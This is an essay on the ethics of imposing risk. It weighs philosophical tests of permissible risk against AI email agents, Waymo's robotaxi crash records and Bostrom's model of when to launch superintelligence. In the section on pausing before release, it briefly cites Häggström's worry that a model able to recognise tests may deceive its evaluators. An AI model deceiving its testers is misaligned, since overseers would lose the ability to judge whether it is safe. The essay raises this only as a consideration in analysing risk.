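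Reciprocity can also excuse too much. Hurd points out that drivers who speed on California freeways, or talk on their phones at the wheel, impose similar risks on one another, yet those risks aren't worth taking. She also argues that if the unfairness lies in benefiting from a one-sided risk, it exists before anyone gets hurt. The owner of an ocelot, a small wildcat, benefits from putting her neighbours at risk from the day she brings it home. Hurd concludes that, by Fletcher's reasoning, the law should tax people for risks instead of letting victims sue them for harms. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the reciprocity principle altogether. He argues that how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity both override who endangered whom.

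In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows an exception if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. The flights may meet this condition in the City version, where each resident comes out $10 ahead, but they fail it in the other two versions, where residents get nothing.

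The table shows the verdicts when the company pays no one in advance.

| Test | City: residents gain $20 each | Region: four million others gain $5 each | Owner: one person gains $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Right against any risk | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Right against risks above 1 in 500,000 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
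| McCarthy's right | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Ex post contractualism | Wrong if a death is foreseeable | Wrong if a death is foreseeable | Wrong if a death is foreseeable |
| Fletcher's reciprocity | Victims can claim compensation | Victims can claim compensation | Victims can claim compensation |
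| Hansson's condition | Permissible if the system is fair | Wrong | Wrong |

Only ex ante contractualism and Hansson's view clearly reverse their verdicts when the beneficiaries change. Both use probabilities without adding one person's gains to another's, and both permit some risks, so they seem to escape Fried's dilemma. Rüger would dispute this for ex ante contractualism, which he thinks implicitly relies on totals. But a resident in the Region version can accept every figure in the example and still object that she gets nothing for her risk, so Decker is wrong that anyone who argues about numbers has become a consequentialist.

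Hansson's condition fits these cases best, but whether it is met depends on how much we count as part of the system. If drones serving the city also fly over the customers' towns, everyone may gain from the whole network even though no single route is fair. A company could abuse the same reasoning by pointing to a remote benefit, such as economic growth, that its victims might one day enjoy. The condition is only useful if the company has to show that each exposed group gains.

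### Driving and releasing an AI system

Most of these tests permit ordinary driving. If each death is valued at $10 million, road deaths alone cost about ten cents per mile driven in America, and most journeys are worth more than that. The risk to any one stranger from a single trip is far below any plausible threshold, and ex ante contractualists can say that nearly everyone's prospects are better with roads than without them. Ex post contractualism seems to forbid driving, because some people are certain to die and nobody can compensate the dead. Most philosophers take results like this as a reason to reject the theory.

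For Fletcher, driving is the standard example of a reciprocal risk: "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." But some people never drive. Oberdiek argues that people should describe a risk in the gravest terms that apply to it. A reviewer of Oberdiek's book in Jotwell, an online law journal, thinks this may be right for pedestrians who never drive, since they are more vulnerable, but too restrictive where people impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits widely. A woman who never drives still relies on ambulances and on lorries that supply the shops. Driving may therefore satisfy Hansson's condition for her even though she poses little risk to drivers, provided that the roads are reasonably safe for pedestrians.

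The risk from an AI agent that answers email can be reciprocal for some people and one-sided for others. If an accountant and her client both use agents that might leak the other's files, they expose each other to similar risks. If the client doesn't use one, only the accountant creates a risk, and on Fletcher's view she owes him compensation for a leak. Hansson's condition would also require the client to gain something, such as a lower fee. As with Hurd's speeding drivers, agents that leak files don't become acceptable just because every accountant in town uses one.

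The tests are less reliable when an AI system could kill everyone. Häggström's model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. On the ex ante view, each person has a complaint about a single micromort, which a modest benefit could outweigh. The ex post view is strict about roads but lenient here, because the model is very unlikely to kill anyone. Endörfer accepts that when no harm is foreseeable, ex post contractualists may discount complaints by their improbability. Ex post contractualists would therefore forbid a vaccine that was practically certain to kill about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, yet they might permit the AI model. Neither kind of contractualist can add up the deaths, so neither can count extinction as worse than a single death by comparing complaints. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse needs another reason, such as the loss of future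 generations.

The verdicts change when the risk is the 10% chance of extinction that Hubinger estimated. No sensible threshold would allow a risk that high, since a right that allowed it would not protect the sleeping neighbour from someone firing a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers. Someone who weighs total benefits against total harms could still approve if the benefits were large enough, and Decker thinks immortality would be. But that calculation needs trustworthy estimates, and Hansson has pointed out that for someone who isn't an expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of a technology's risk.

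The clearest reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that the risks from AI aren't reciprocal. Two AI companies that race each other may impose similar risks on one another, but the rest of humanity imposes no comparable risk on either of them. A woman can consistently drive to work, accept the danger from other drivers, and object to a one-sided danger thousands of times larger. Fletcher would let an activity that creates such a danger continue and make the company pay for the harm, but after extinction there would be nobody to pay or to receive the money, so his reason for preferring compensation to a ban doesn't apply. Hansson's condition could in principle allow advanced AI, but a developer would have to show that the risk was part of a fair system and that each person exposed stood to gain, which is much harder than showing that people accept the risks of driving.

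### The designer's total and the user's single risk

All of these tests apply to decisions, and the designer of an AI system faces a different decision from its user. Thoma asks whether a system such as a self-driving car chooses on behalf of its user, who meets a dangerous situation perhaps once in a lifetime, or on behalf of designers and regulators, who decide how thousands of cars will act in the same situation. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

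In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car behind crashes into it and both people in that car die. The passenger of the self-driving car is safe either way. Expected deaths are 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Most designers would program the car to minimise expected deaths, so it would change lanes.

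Suppose a designer must decide 100,000 independent cases like this at once. Staying in the lane leads to an expected 300 deaths and changing lanes to 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing causes more than 250. The chance that changing lanes causes more deaths than staying is roughly 1 in 10,000. The caution that seemed reasonable for one driver would almost certainly cause more deaths across the fleet.

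Having many users does not by itself create this conflict. Suppose an AI assistant exposes each of its 500 million users to one micromort a year. The designer expects 500 deaths a year, while each user sees a risk too small to worry about. But the total benefit is also 500 million times one user's benefit, so a user and a designer who both compare expected harms and benefits will agree. They disagree if the user is willing to accept a worse average outcome to avoid the worst one, as in Thoma's example, or if the risk falls on people who don't use the assistant. Ex post contractualists would also judge the designer's choice differently from a user's, because the designer foreseeably causes hundreds of deaths and no single user foreseeably causes any.

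Thoma finds serious drawbacks to both options. Letting users choose their own risk settings respects reasonable disagreement, but more people will probably die. Letting designers decide saves lives, but it gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and it produces some decisions that careful people would reject. Sharing responsibility between users and designers is also hard to defend, because it seems unfair to blame a car's owner for a manoeuvre that makes sense only as a policy for 100,000 cars, or to blame designers for extra deaths caused by the caution users wanted. The person stumbling at the roadside is neither the user nor the designer, so someone else, such as a regulator, would have to represent her.

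The designer's argument also depends on the cases being independent. If every car in the fleet has the same fault that makes it miscalculate the speed of traffic behind, the crashes will cluster, and changing lanes could kill far more than 200 people. Having many cars then no longer makes the better average almost certain. A company deciding whether to release a model that could kill everyone has an even weaker argument, because there would be no later cases to balance an extinction.

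## Is it enough for a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver?

Of all AI risks, the risk from self-driving cars is the best suited to comparison with an everyday one. A self-driving taxi does the same job as a taxi with a driver, on the same streets, and can injure people in the same ways. Analysts can measure the risk of both in crashes per mile. The comparison also meets Hansson's condition that the risks be options in one decision, since a trip in one can replace a trip in the other.

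The usual reply, that drivers chose their risk, is also weaker here. A pedestrian never agreed to share the street with either robotaxis or human drivers. A robotaxi that replaces an ordinary car therefore swaps one imposed risk for another, and she has good reason to want the smaller one. The dispute is over whether a lower average risk is enough.

### What the crash records show

The most detailed figures come from Waymo, a sister company of Google. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

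| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and yearly mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault and classified each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

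Crash rates per mile can still mislead if they count different things. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crashes per mile with total crashes per mile of traffic would make the robotaxi look about twice as dangerous as it is, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers.

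Police also never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. The researchers raised the any-injury benchmark to allow for this, which helps Waymo, but the reduction would still be about three-quarters without the correction.

A harder problem is that the average for human drivers may include people who are drunk or driving old cars with poor brakes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a "risk subsidy". In their example, a self-driving fleet has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, even though the computer driver is more dangerous than a person driving the same model would be.

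Insurance data suggest that modern safety features do not explain Waymo's results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, which included a benchmark of recent human-driven cars with those features. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than that benchmark. Waymo carried out the comparison with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent.

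A standard based on human drivers also varies from city to city. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet their rate was 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and only 71% below it in Phoenix, because the benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. A company could therefore improve its safety record relative to humans by moving to a city where human drivers have more injury crashes.

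These results come from one company and are weak evidence about its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it doesn't use mileage, so it compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. By a rough calculation, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles at the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly, they would have a 6% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the usual 5% standard for significance.

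The comparison is less favorable to Waymo if the benchmark is a sober driver. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, that unimpaired drivers drive perhaps 200 million miles per death. At that rate, they would cause about 1.4 deaths over Waymo's distance, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 26% chance of causing no deaths.

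The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. In another study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Koopman and Widen warn that deaths may not follow the pattern of milder crashes, because one faulty update or a city-wide power cut could affect hundreds of identical cars at once. Miles driven before an update also provide little evidence about faults the update introduces.

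### The argument from fewer deaths

If self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, anyone who judges a technology by its total harm has a strong reason to allow them, and perhaps to hurry. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving about four million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, a city that delayed a service of that size for a year would fail to prevent about 45 such crashes.

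The best-known version of the argument comes from a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), the report estimated that releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would begin preventing deaths sooner, and their extra miles on the road would help engineers improve them faster.

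The second reason, that early mileage speeds up learning, could also justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers if doing so later prevented enough harm, which most people would not accept. Koopman and Widen object that this makes today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. The argument also assumes that the technology will improve as promised. Waymo doesn't need this argument on surface streets, where its cars already injure fewer people than human drivers do, but a new competitor might.

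The total also depends on what the robotaxi replaces. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap rides could add traffic and draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer per passenger mile than cars. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates its case, because if its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, each mile of human driving they replace would have to lead to more than four and a half extra robotaxi miles before injuries rose. That answers the concern about extra traffic, but not the concern about passengers switching from buses and trains.

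### When more of the dead are pedestrians

Total road deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman imagines a world in which affluent people ride in robotaxis that never kill their passengers, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. The table uses road deaths in 2024 to show how this could happen. Design A follows Koopman's example. Design B is a more cautious car that leaves pedestrians no worse off than today and halves the other deaths. The last two rows assume that 340 million Americans share the risks evenly.

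| | Today | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians killed a year | 7,080 | 21,240 | 7,080 |
| Others killed a year | 32,174 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Total | 39,254 | 21,240 | 23,080 |
| Yearly risk to someone who rides and walks | 115 micromorts | 62 | 68 |
| Yearly risk to someone who only walks | 21 micromorts | 62 | 21 |

Both designs save many lives, and A saves 1,840 more a year than B. But A triples the danger to a woman who walks because she can't afford to ride. Compared with B, it raises her risk by about 42 micromorts a year and lowers the average rider's by about five. Someone who adds up deaths should choose A, but an ex ante contractualist should choose B because the walker's complaint is much larger than the rider's. Hansson's condition also rules out A, unless the walker gains something else that makes up for the danger.

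If B is chosen, 1,840 people a year will die who could have lived. Most Americans both ride and walk, so most would be safer under A. The objection to A therefore depends on the minority who only walk, and a government could weaken it by subsidising their rides. Subsidies could not remove the objection completely, because some people, such as young children playing outside, would still face more danger under A without riding much.

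European advisers have sided with pedestrians. According to Koopman and Widen, a German ethics commission decided in 2017 that licensing self-driving cars would be unjustifiable unless they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. A 2020 report for the European Commission went further, recommending that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if the total risk fell. Applied strictly, that rule would block a car that saved thousands of people if it slightly increased the risk to one small group. Koopman's version is easier to defend because it forbids only a "substantive" increase in risk for an identifiable group.

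Waymo's record on city streets has so far been the reverse of Koopman's example. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, a larger drop than for injury crashes as a whole. Pedestrians may have recognised this advantage before much data was available. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

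But these categories are broad, and a good result for pedestrians in general could hide a bad one for road workers. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). The problem recurred, and on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

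Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, so a few incidents don't prove that robotaxis are more dangerous to road workers. The impressive figures from city streets don't prove that robotaxis are safer on freeways either, because they exclude freeway driving, and Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison. The DMV removed the cars only from roads where they had not been shown to be safer than human drivers.

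### Driving that would be negligent in a person

To issue a permit, California's DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", as the state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2026), explains. The cars don't have to be safer than human drivers. A car can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Koopman imagines a city full of robotaxis that all drive like an average 18-year-old. They have no particular defect for a regulator to recall, but they make the roads more dangerous because most human drivers are older and safer. Conversely, a fleet with an excellent average safety record may have a fault that nobody would excuse in a person.

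Koopman's most extreme example is of the second kind. Suppose that computers drive every car in America and road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but each of the 10,000 victims is a child in a school-zone crossing, killed by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. Koopman predicts that the public would find this intolerable, despite the 30,000 lives saved.

The prediction is surely right, but public anger alone doesn't make the system wrong. If the only alternative were to go back to 40,000 deaths, there would be a serious case for keeping the robotaxis. The example is persuasive mainly because the company could repair the cars instead. Ten thousand deaths with the same cause point to a fault that engineers can find, so the company should compare its cars with repaired ones as well as with human drivers. A pattern of similar accidents is therefore a reason to demand a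 repair even when the cars are safer than human drivers on average.

Koopman and Widen, a law professor, also point out that courts decide whether a driver was negligent in a particular crash, and that a good record does not excuse her. As they put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want courts to hold a computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. The cars could still be allowed on the road. A company whose fleet saves lives overall can owe compensation to someone hit by one of its cars that ran a red light, just as a good surgeon can owe damages for leaving a sponge inside a patient.

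The comparison with a negligent person has limits. A human driver who runs a red light may have been texting, and blame gives her and others a reason to stop doing it. Blame cannot deter software in this way, and punishing a sleeping passenger would not improve it. Focusing on blame can also distract from crashes that the car could have avoided. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The following driver is legally at fault every time, yet the robotaxis have made the road more dangerous. Waymo's fleet had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than the benchmark. This was by far the smallest of its significant improvements, and such crashes made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

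Some dangerous behaviour also never appears in crash data, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone still adds to the company's crash-free miles. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls of Waymo's fleet, including one for how the cars behaved around stopped school buses and one after cars drove onto flooded roads.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

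In surveys conducted before driverless taxis were common, people usually wanted self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because few respondents could have ridden in such a car. Insurance Journal (2018) reported a study in which researchers proposed that self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. To satisfy half of the respondents, however, the risk of death had to be 350 times lower than the current global traffic risk. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, which describes four studies in China and South Korea, also found that people wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe.

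On city streets, Waymo's cars now exceed the lower of these margins but remain far below the higher one of 350 times. They are about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark for injury crashes and about 19 times as safe for crashes with a serious injury or death. Nobody yet knows the ratio for deaths alone.

Shariff and colleagues tried to find out why people want self-driving cars to be so much safer than human drivers. They asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be, compared with the average driver, before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents.

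Participants also thought highly of their own driving. The median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves safer required self-driving cars to be safer, and self-rating predicted the level of safety they required better than age or gender did. Participants could not rate themselves worse than average on this scale, but people still overrated themselves in a second survey that allowed it.

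Overconfidence was only part of the explanation. At high levels of safety, such as 75% or 90% fewer accidents, people were more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car. Shariff and colleagues suggest that lack of control contributes, citing a review which found that people trust algorithms less when they feel less control over them. Their survey did not test this, and it gives some reason for doubt. A passenger can tell a human driver to slow down, which may matter, but she isn't steering in either car, so giving up the wheel cannot explain the difference. The Chinese and Korean studies found that, at equal safety, people accepted less risk from the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it aroused more negative feelings.

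The safety margin that people demand before riding in a robotaxi is the wrong standard for permitting robotaxis on public roads. A careful, sober driver who switches to a robotaxi that is only slightly safer than the average driver may increase her own risk, so she is right to want a larger margin. But when she crosses the street, her risk depends on how other people drive, and a robotaxi that isn't safe enough to replace her own driving may still be safer than the average driver coming towards her.

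At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether the public would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, given the promise of greater safety. "I think that society will," she replied, according to *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*. She also said that Waymo expects such a day to come and plans for it, and that it doesn't think in terms of how many incidents are allowable. The Independent headlined its report *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Daily Dot reported that many people found her remarks callous, and also quoted her as saying that the challenge was to make sure society sets "a high enough bar on safety" for companies.

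Mawakana was predicting what people will accept, not arguing that they should accept it, and the evidence for the prediction is mixed. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, suspended operations after a single crash in San Francisco in October 2023. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo was still operating in 15 cities that November. But another car had hit the man first, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to a death that a robotaxi plainly caused.

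## Is building superintelligence more like Russian roulette or risky surgery?

Robotaxis replace a risk that human drivers already impose. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of mental work, could add the new risk of killing everyone. Stuart Russell likens the race to build such a system to Russian roulette, and TeamDay's *Stuart Russell* quotes his objection that the companies are playing "without our permission". With this comparison, Russell accuses the companies both of risking lives for no good reason and of risking other people's lives.

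Russell blames governments as well as companies. In Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, an interview from February 2026, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private firms play this game. He believes the head of every main AI company wants to disarm, but investors would fire anyone who did so alone. Häggström also thinks competition helps explain the race, but denies that this automatically excuses it. The taxi driver in his story, who offers to jump a rising bridge, would have no better excuse if his employer sacked drivers for running late.

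The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die within months without an operation. The operation could kill him sooner, but it could also give him many healthy years. Humanity's disease is ageing and ordinary illness, which cause most of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, and the hoped-for cure is the medicine that a superintelligence could develop. Decker defends a large risk of extinction with much the same argument, but Bostrom also calculates how large a risk the cure could be worth.

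### How a 97% risk can lengthen the average life

Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that rejuvenation treatments will keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at roughly 1,400 more years of life. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

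(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. At 97%, people would live another 42 years on average, two more than without the launch.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching is then better if

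x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and years of equal value, this gives 97% again. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would rise to 67%.

Even the 33% limit is high, because the calculation treats every year of life as equally valuable. By the same arithmetic, a 10% chance of immediate death is worth taking for any gain of more than about four and a half years. Bostrom accepts that people are more cautious than that. He thinks few would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and his later models account for this caution.

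The limit falls much further if the benefit is money instead of longer life. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which explosive growth from AI outweighs the risk of extinction only if AI also greatly lengthens people's lives, or if their satisfaction rises almost with the logarithm of their income, so that each doubling of income adds about as much as the one before. If satisfaction levels off faster than that, it approaches a ceiling, and even unlimited wealth cannot make up for more than a small chance of extinction. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports a calculation by economists in which typical risk aversion puts the acceptable risk of extinction below one in 100,000. The surgery comparison therefore depends on AI lengthening lives, and a company that promises only faster growth cannot use Bostrom's 97% to justify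 its risks.

### When to operate

A heart patient can put off the operation in the hope of a better surgeon, but the disease may kill him first. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r, life expectancy is highest with a launch after

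t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if the part in square brackets is 1 or less.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, which makes r about 0.051, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. Life expectancy is 774 years with this delay and 700 with an immediate launch.

Under the formula, the longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. A wait of less than two years would be enough if the risk fell by 90% a year, but if it fell by only 1% a year, it would be best to launch at once because waiting would achieve so little.

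Bostrom then adds complications. The table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and each row adds one assumption.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 32% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 15 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 9 years | 31% |

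Discounting the future favors a later launch, because the danger is immediate while most of the benefit lies centuries away. The better life would be after the launch, the stronger the case for launching sooner, since each year of delay postpones that life. But even if life would be enormously better, waiting can still be justified when the risk is high and falling fast enough, because it gives people a better chance of reaching that life.

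The basic model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so a fifth of the people now alive would die during a nine-year wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure would be about 7%, because most people are young and won't die for decades. With realistic death rates, the best wait in this example would be longer.

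Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. On that assumption, the best plan in his models is often to get to AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Such a pause is most useful if researchers can tell whether the system has become safe. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, so it usually passes. The tests expose very dangerous systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Häggström raises a more basic problem: a model clever enough to recognise a test may deceive the people running it. A longer pause could then produce more passed tests without much more evidence that the system is safe.

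A patient may also have an alternative to surgery, such as a new drug. Bostrom considers the possibility that researchers will find a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of much weaker AI systems. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. His case for haste therefore relies on the assumption that no such treatment is coming soon.

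### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It covers only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. It also treats the launch date as something one person could set, although no company or government controls it.

An attempt to delay could also backfire. Bostrom warns that a pause might move research to less careful developers or into secret military projects. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making later progress more sudden and more dangerous. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide might require a government with frightening powers. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, but the possibilities are good reasons not to read a nine-year wait in the model as an argument for a nine-year ban.

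In the model, extinction is also equivalent to any other way of losing the same number of lives. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A plan to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three another 1,400 years each would pass his first test, since average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. When a reader raised this case, Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. This is a fair answer, but in giving it he concedes that a longer average life is not enough to make a risk permissible.

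### One operation for eight billion patients

A heart patient who chooses risky surgery decides only for himself, and other patients can still refuse it. Launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone at once, including people who would rather wait.

The best date also differs from person to person. Suppose an 80-year-old can expect eight more years of life and a 20-year-old 60, and the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the 80-year-old should want a launch today and the 20-year-old should want to wait about 15 years, by which time the older person would have only a 16% chance of being alive. They could choose different dates for surgery, but one of them has to accept a date that suits the other for the launch of superintelligence.

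Bostrom recognises this conflict. He argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would usually favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. But this depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that missing the years after that is not. On that view, the young have the stronger claim, so the launch should come later.

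Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would trade no more than a month. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more years.

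The argument from the worse off also depends on the poor and the sick getting the cure. Bostrom's formulas assign everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, and he sets aside the possibility that some countries or individuals will gain much more than others. Suppose that only one person in ten receives rejuvenation treatment and the rest still have 40 years. The average is then 176 years, so the formula allows a risk of up to 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives for nothing. That would violate Hansson's condition that a system of risk-taking must work to the advantage of each person exposed. If everyone received the cure and the risk were low enough, Bostrom's argument could meet that part of the condition, unlike comparisons with driving.

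A small change to Häggström's taxi story makes it fairer to Bostrom. Suppose that one of the three passengers is having a heart attack and has a 10% chance of dying if the taxi waits for the bridge to come down. Jumping the gap still carries a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 if the taxi waits and 0.04 if it jumps, so the family might well tell the driver to jump, but the driver still has to ask them first. Launching a superintelligence is more like this jump than like roulette or surgery, because the jump has a serious purpose, the sickest passenger gains most from it, and a crash would kill everyone.

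Häggström lists three differences between the original taxi ride and the release of a powerful AI model. Nobody has reliable odds for the AI, the stakes are vastly greater, and the company doesn't ask the people at risk. He thinks all three increase the company's duty of restraint. But it isn't clear that the greater stakes do, because they include the possible benefit. A cure for ageing is worth far more than five minutes, and for people already alive it may be comparable to what they would lose.

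### Consent and care for others

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When another reader objected that the model lets a planner choose the date of the patient's operation, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform whoever ought to decide about AI.

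This answer defends the paper as a piece of analysis, since a doctor who tells a patient the odds has not forced him to do anything, but it doesn't justify a company launching superintelligence without asking. Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die within the hour. But a surgeon who operated without asking on a patient who was awake and could expect to live another 40 years would commit a serious wrong, even if the operation succeeded. Bostrom's comparison therefore answers the charge that the gamble is pointless, but not Russell's complaint about permission.

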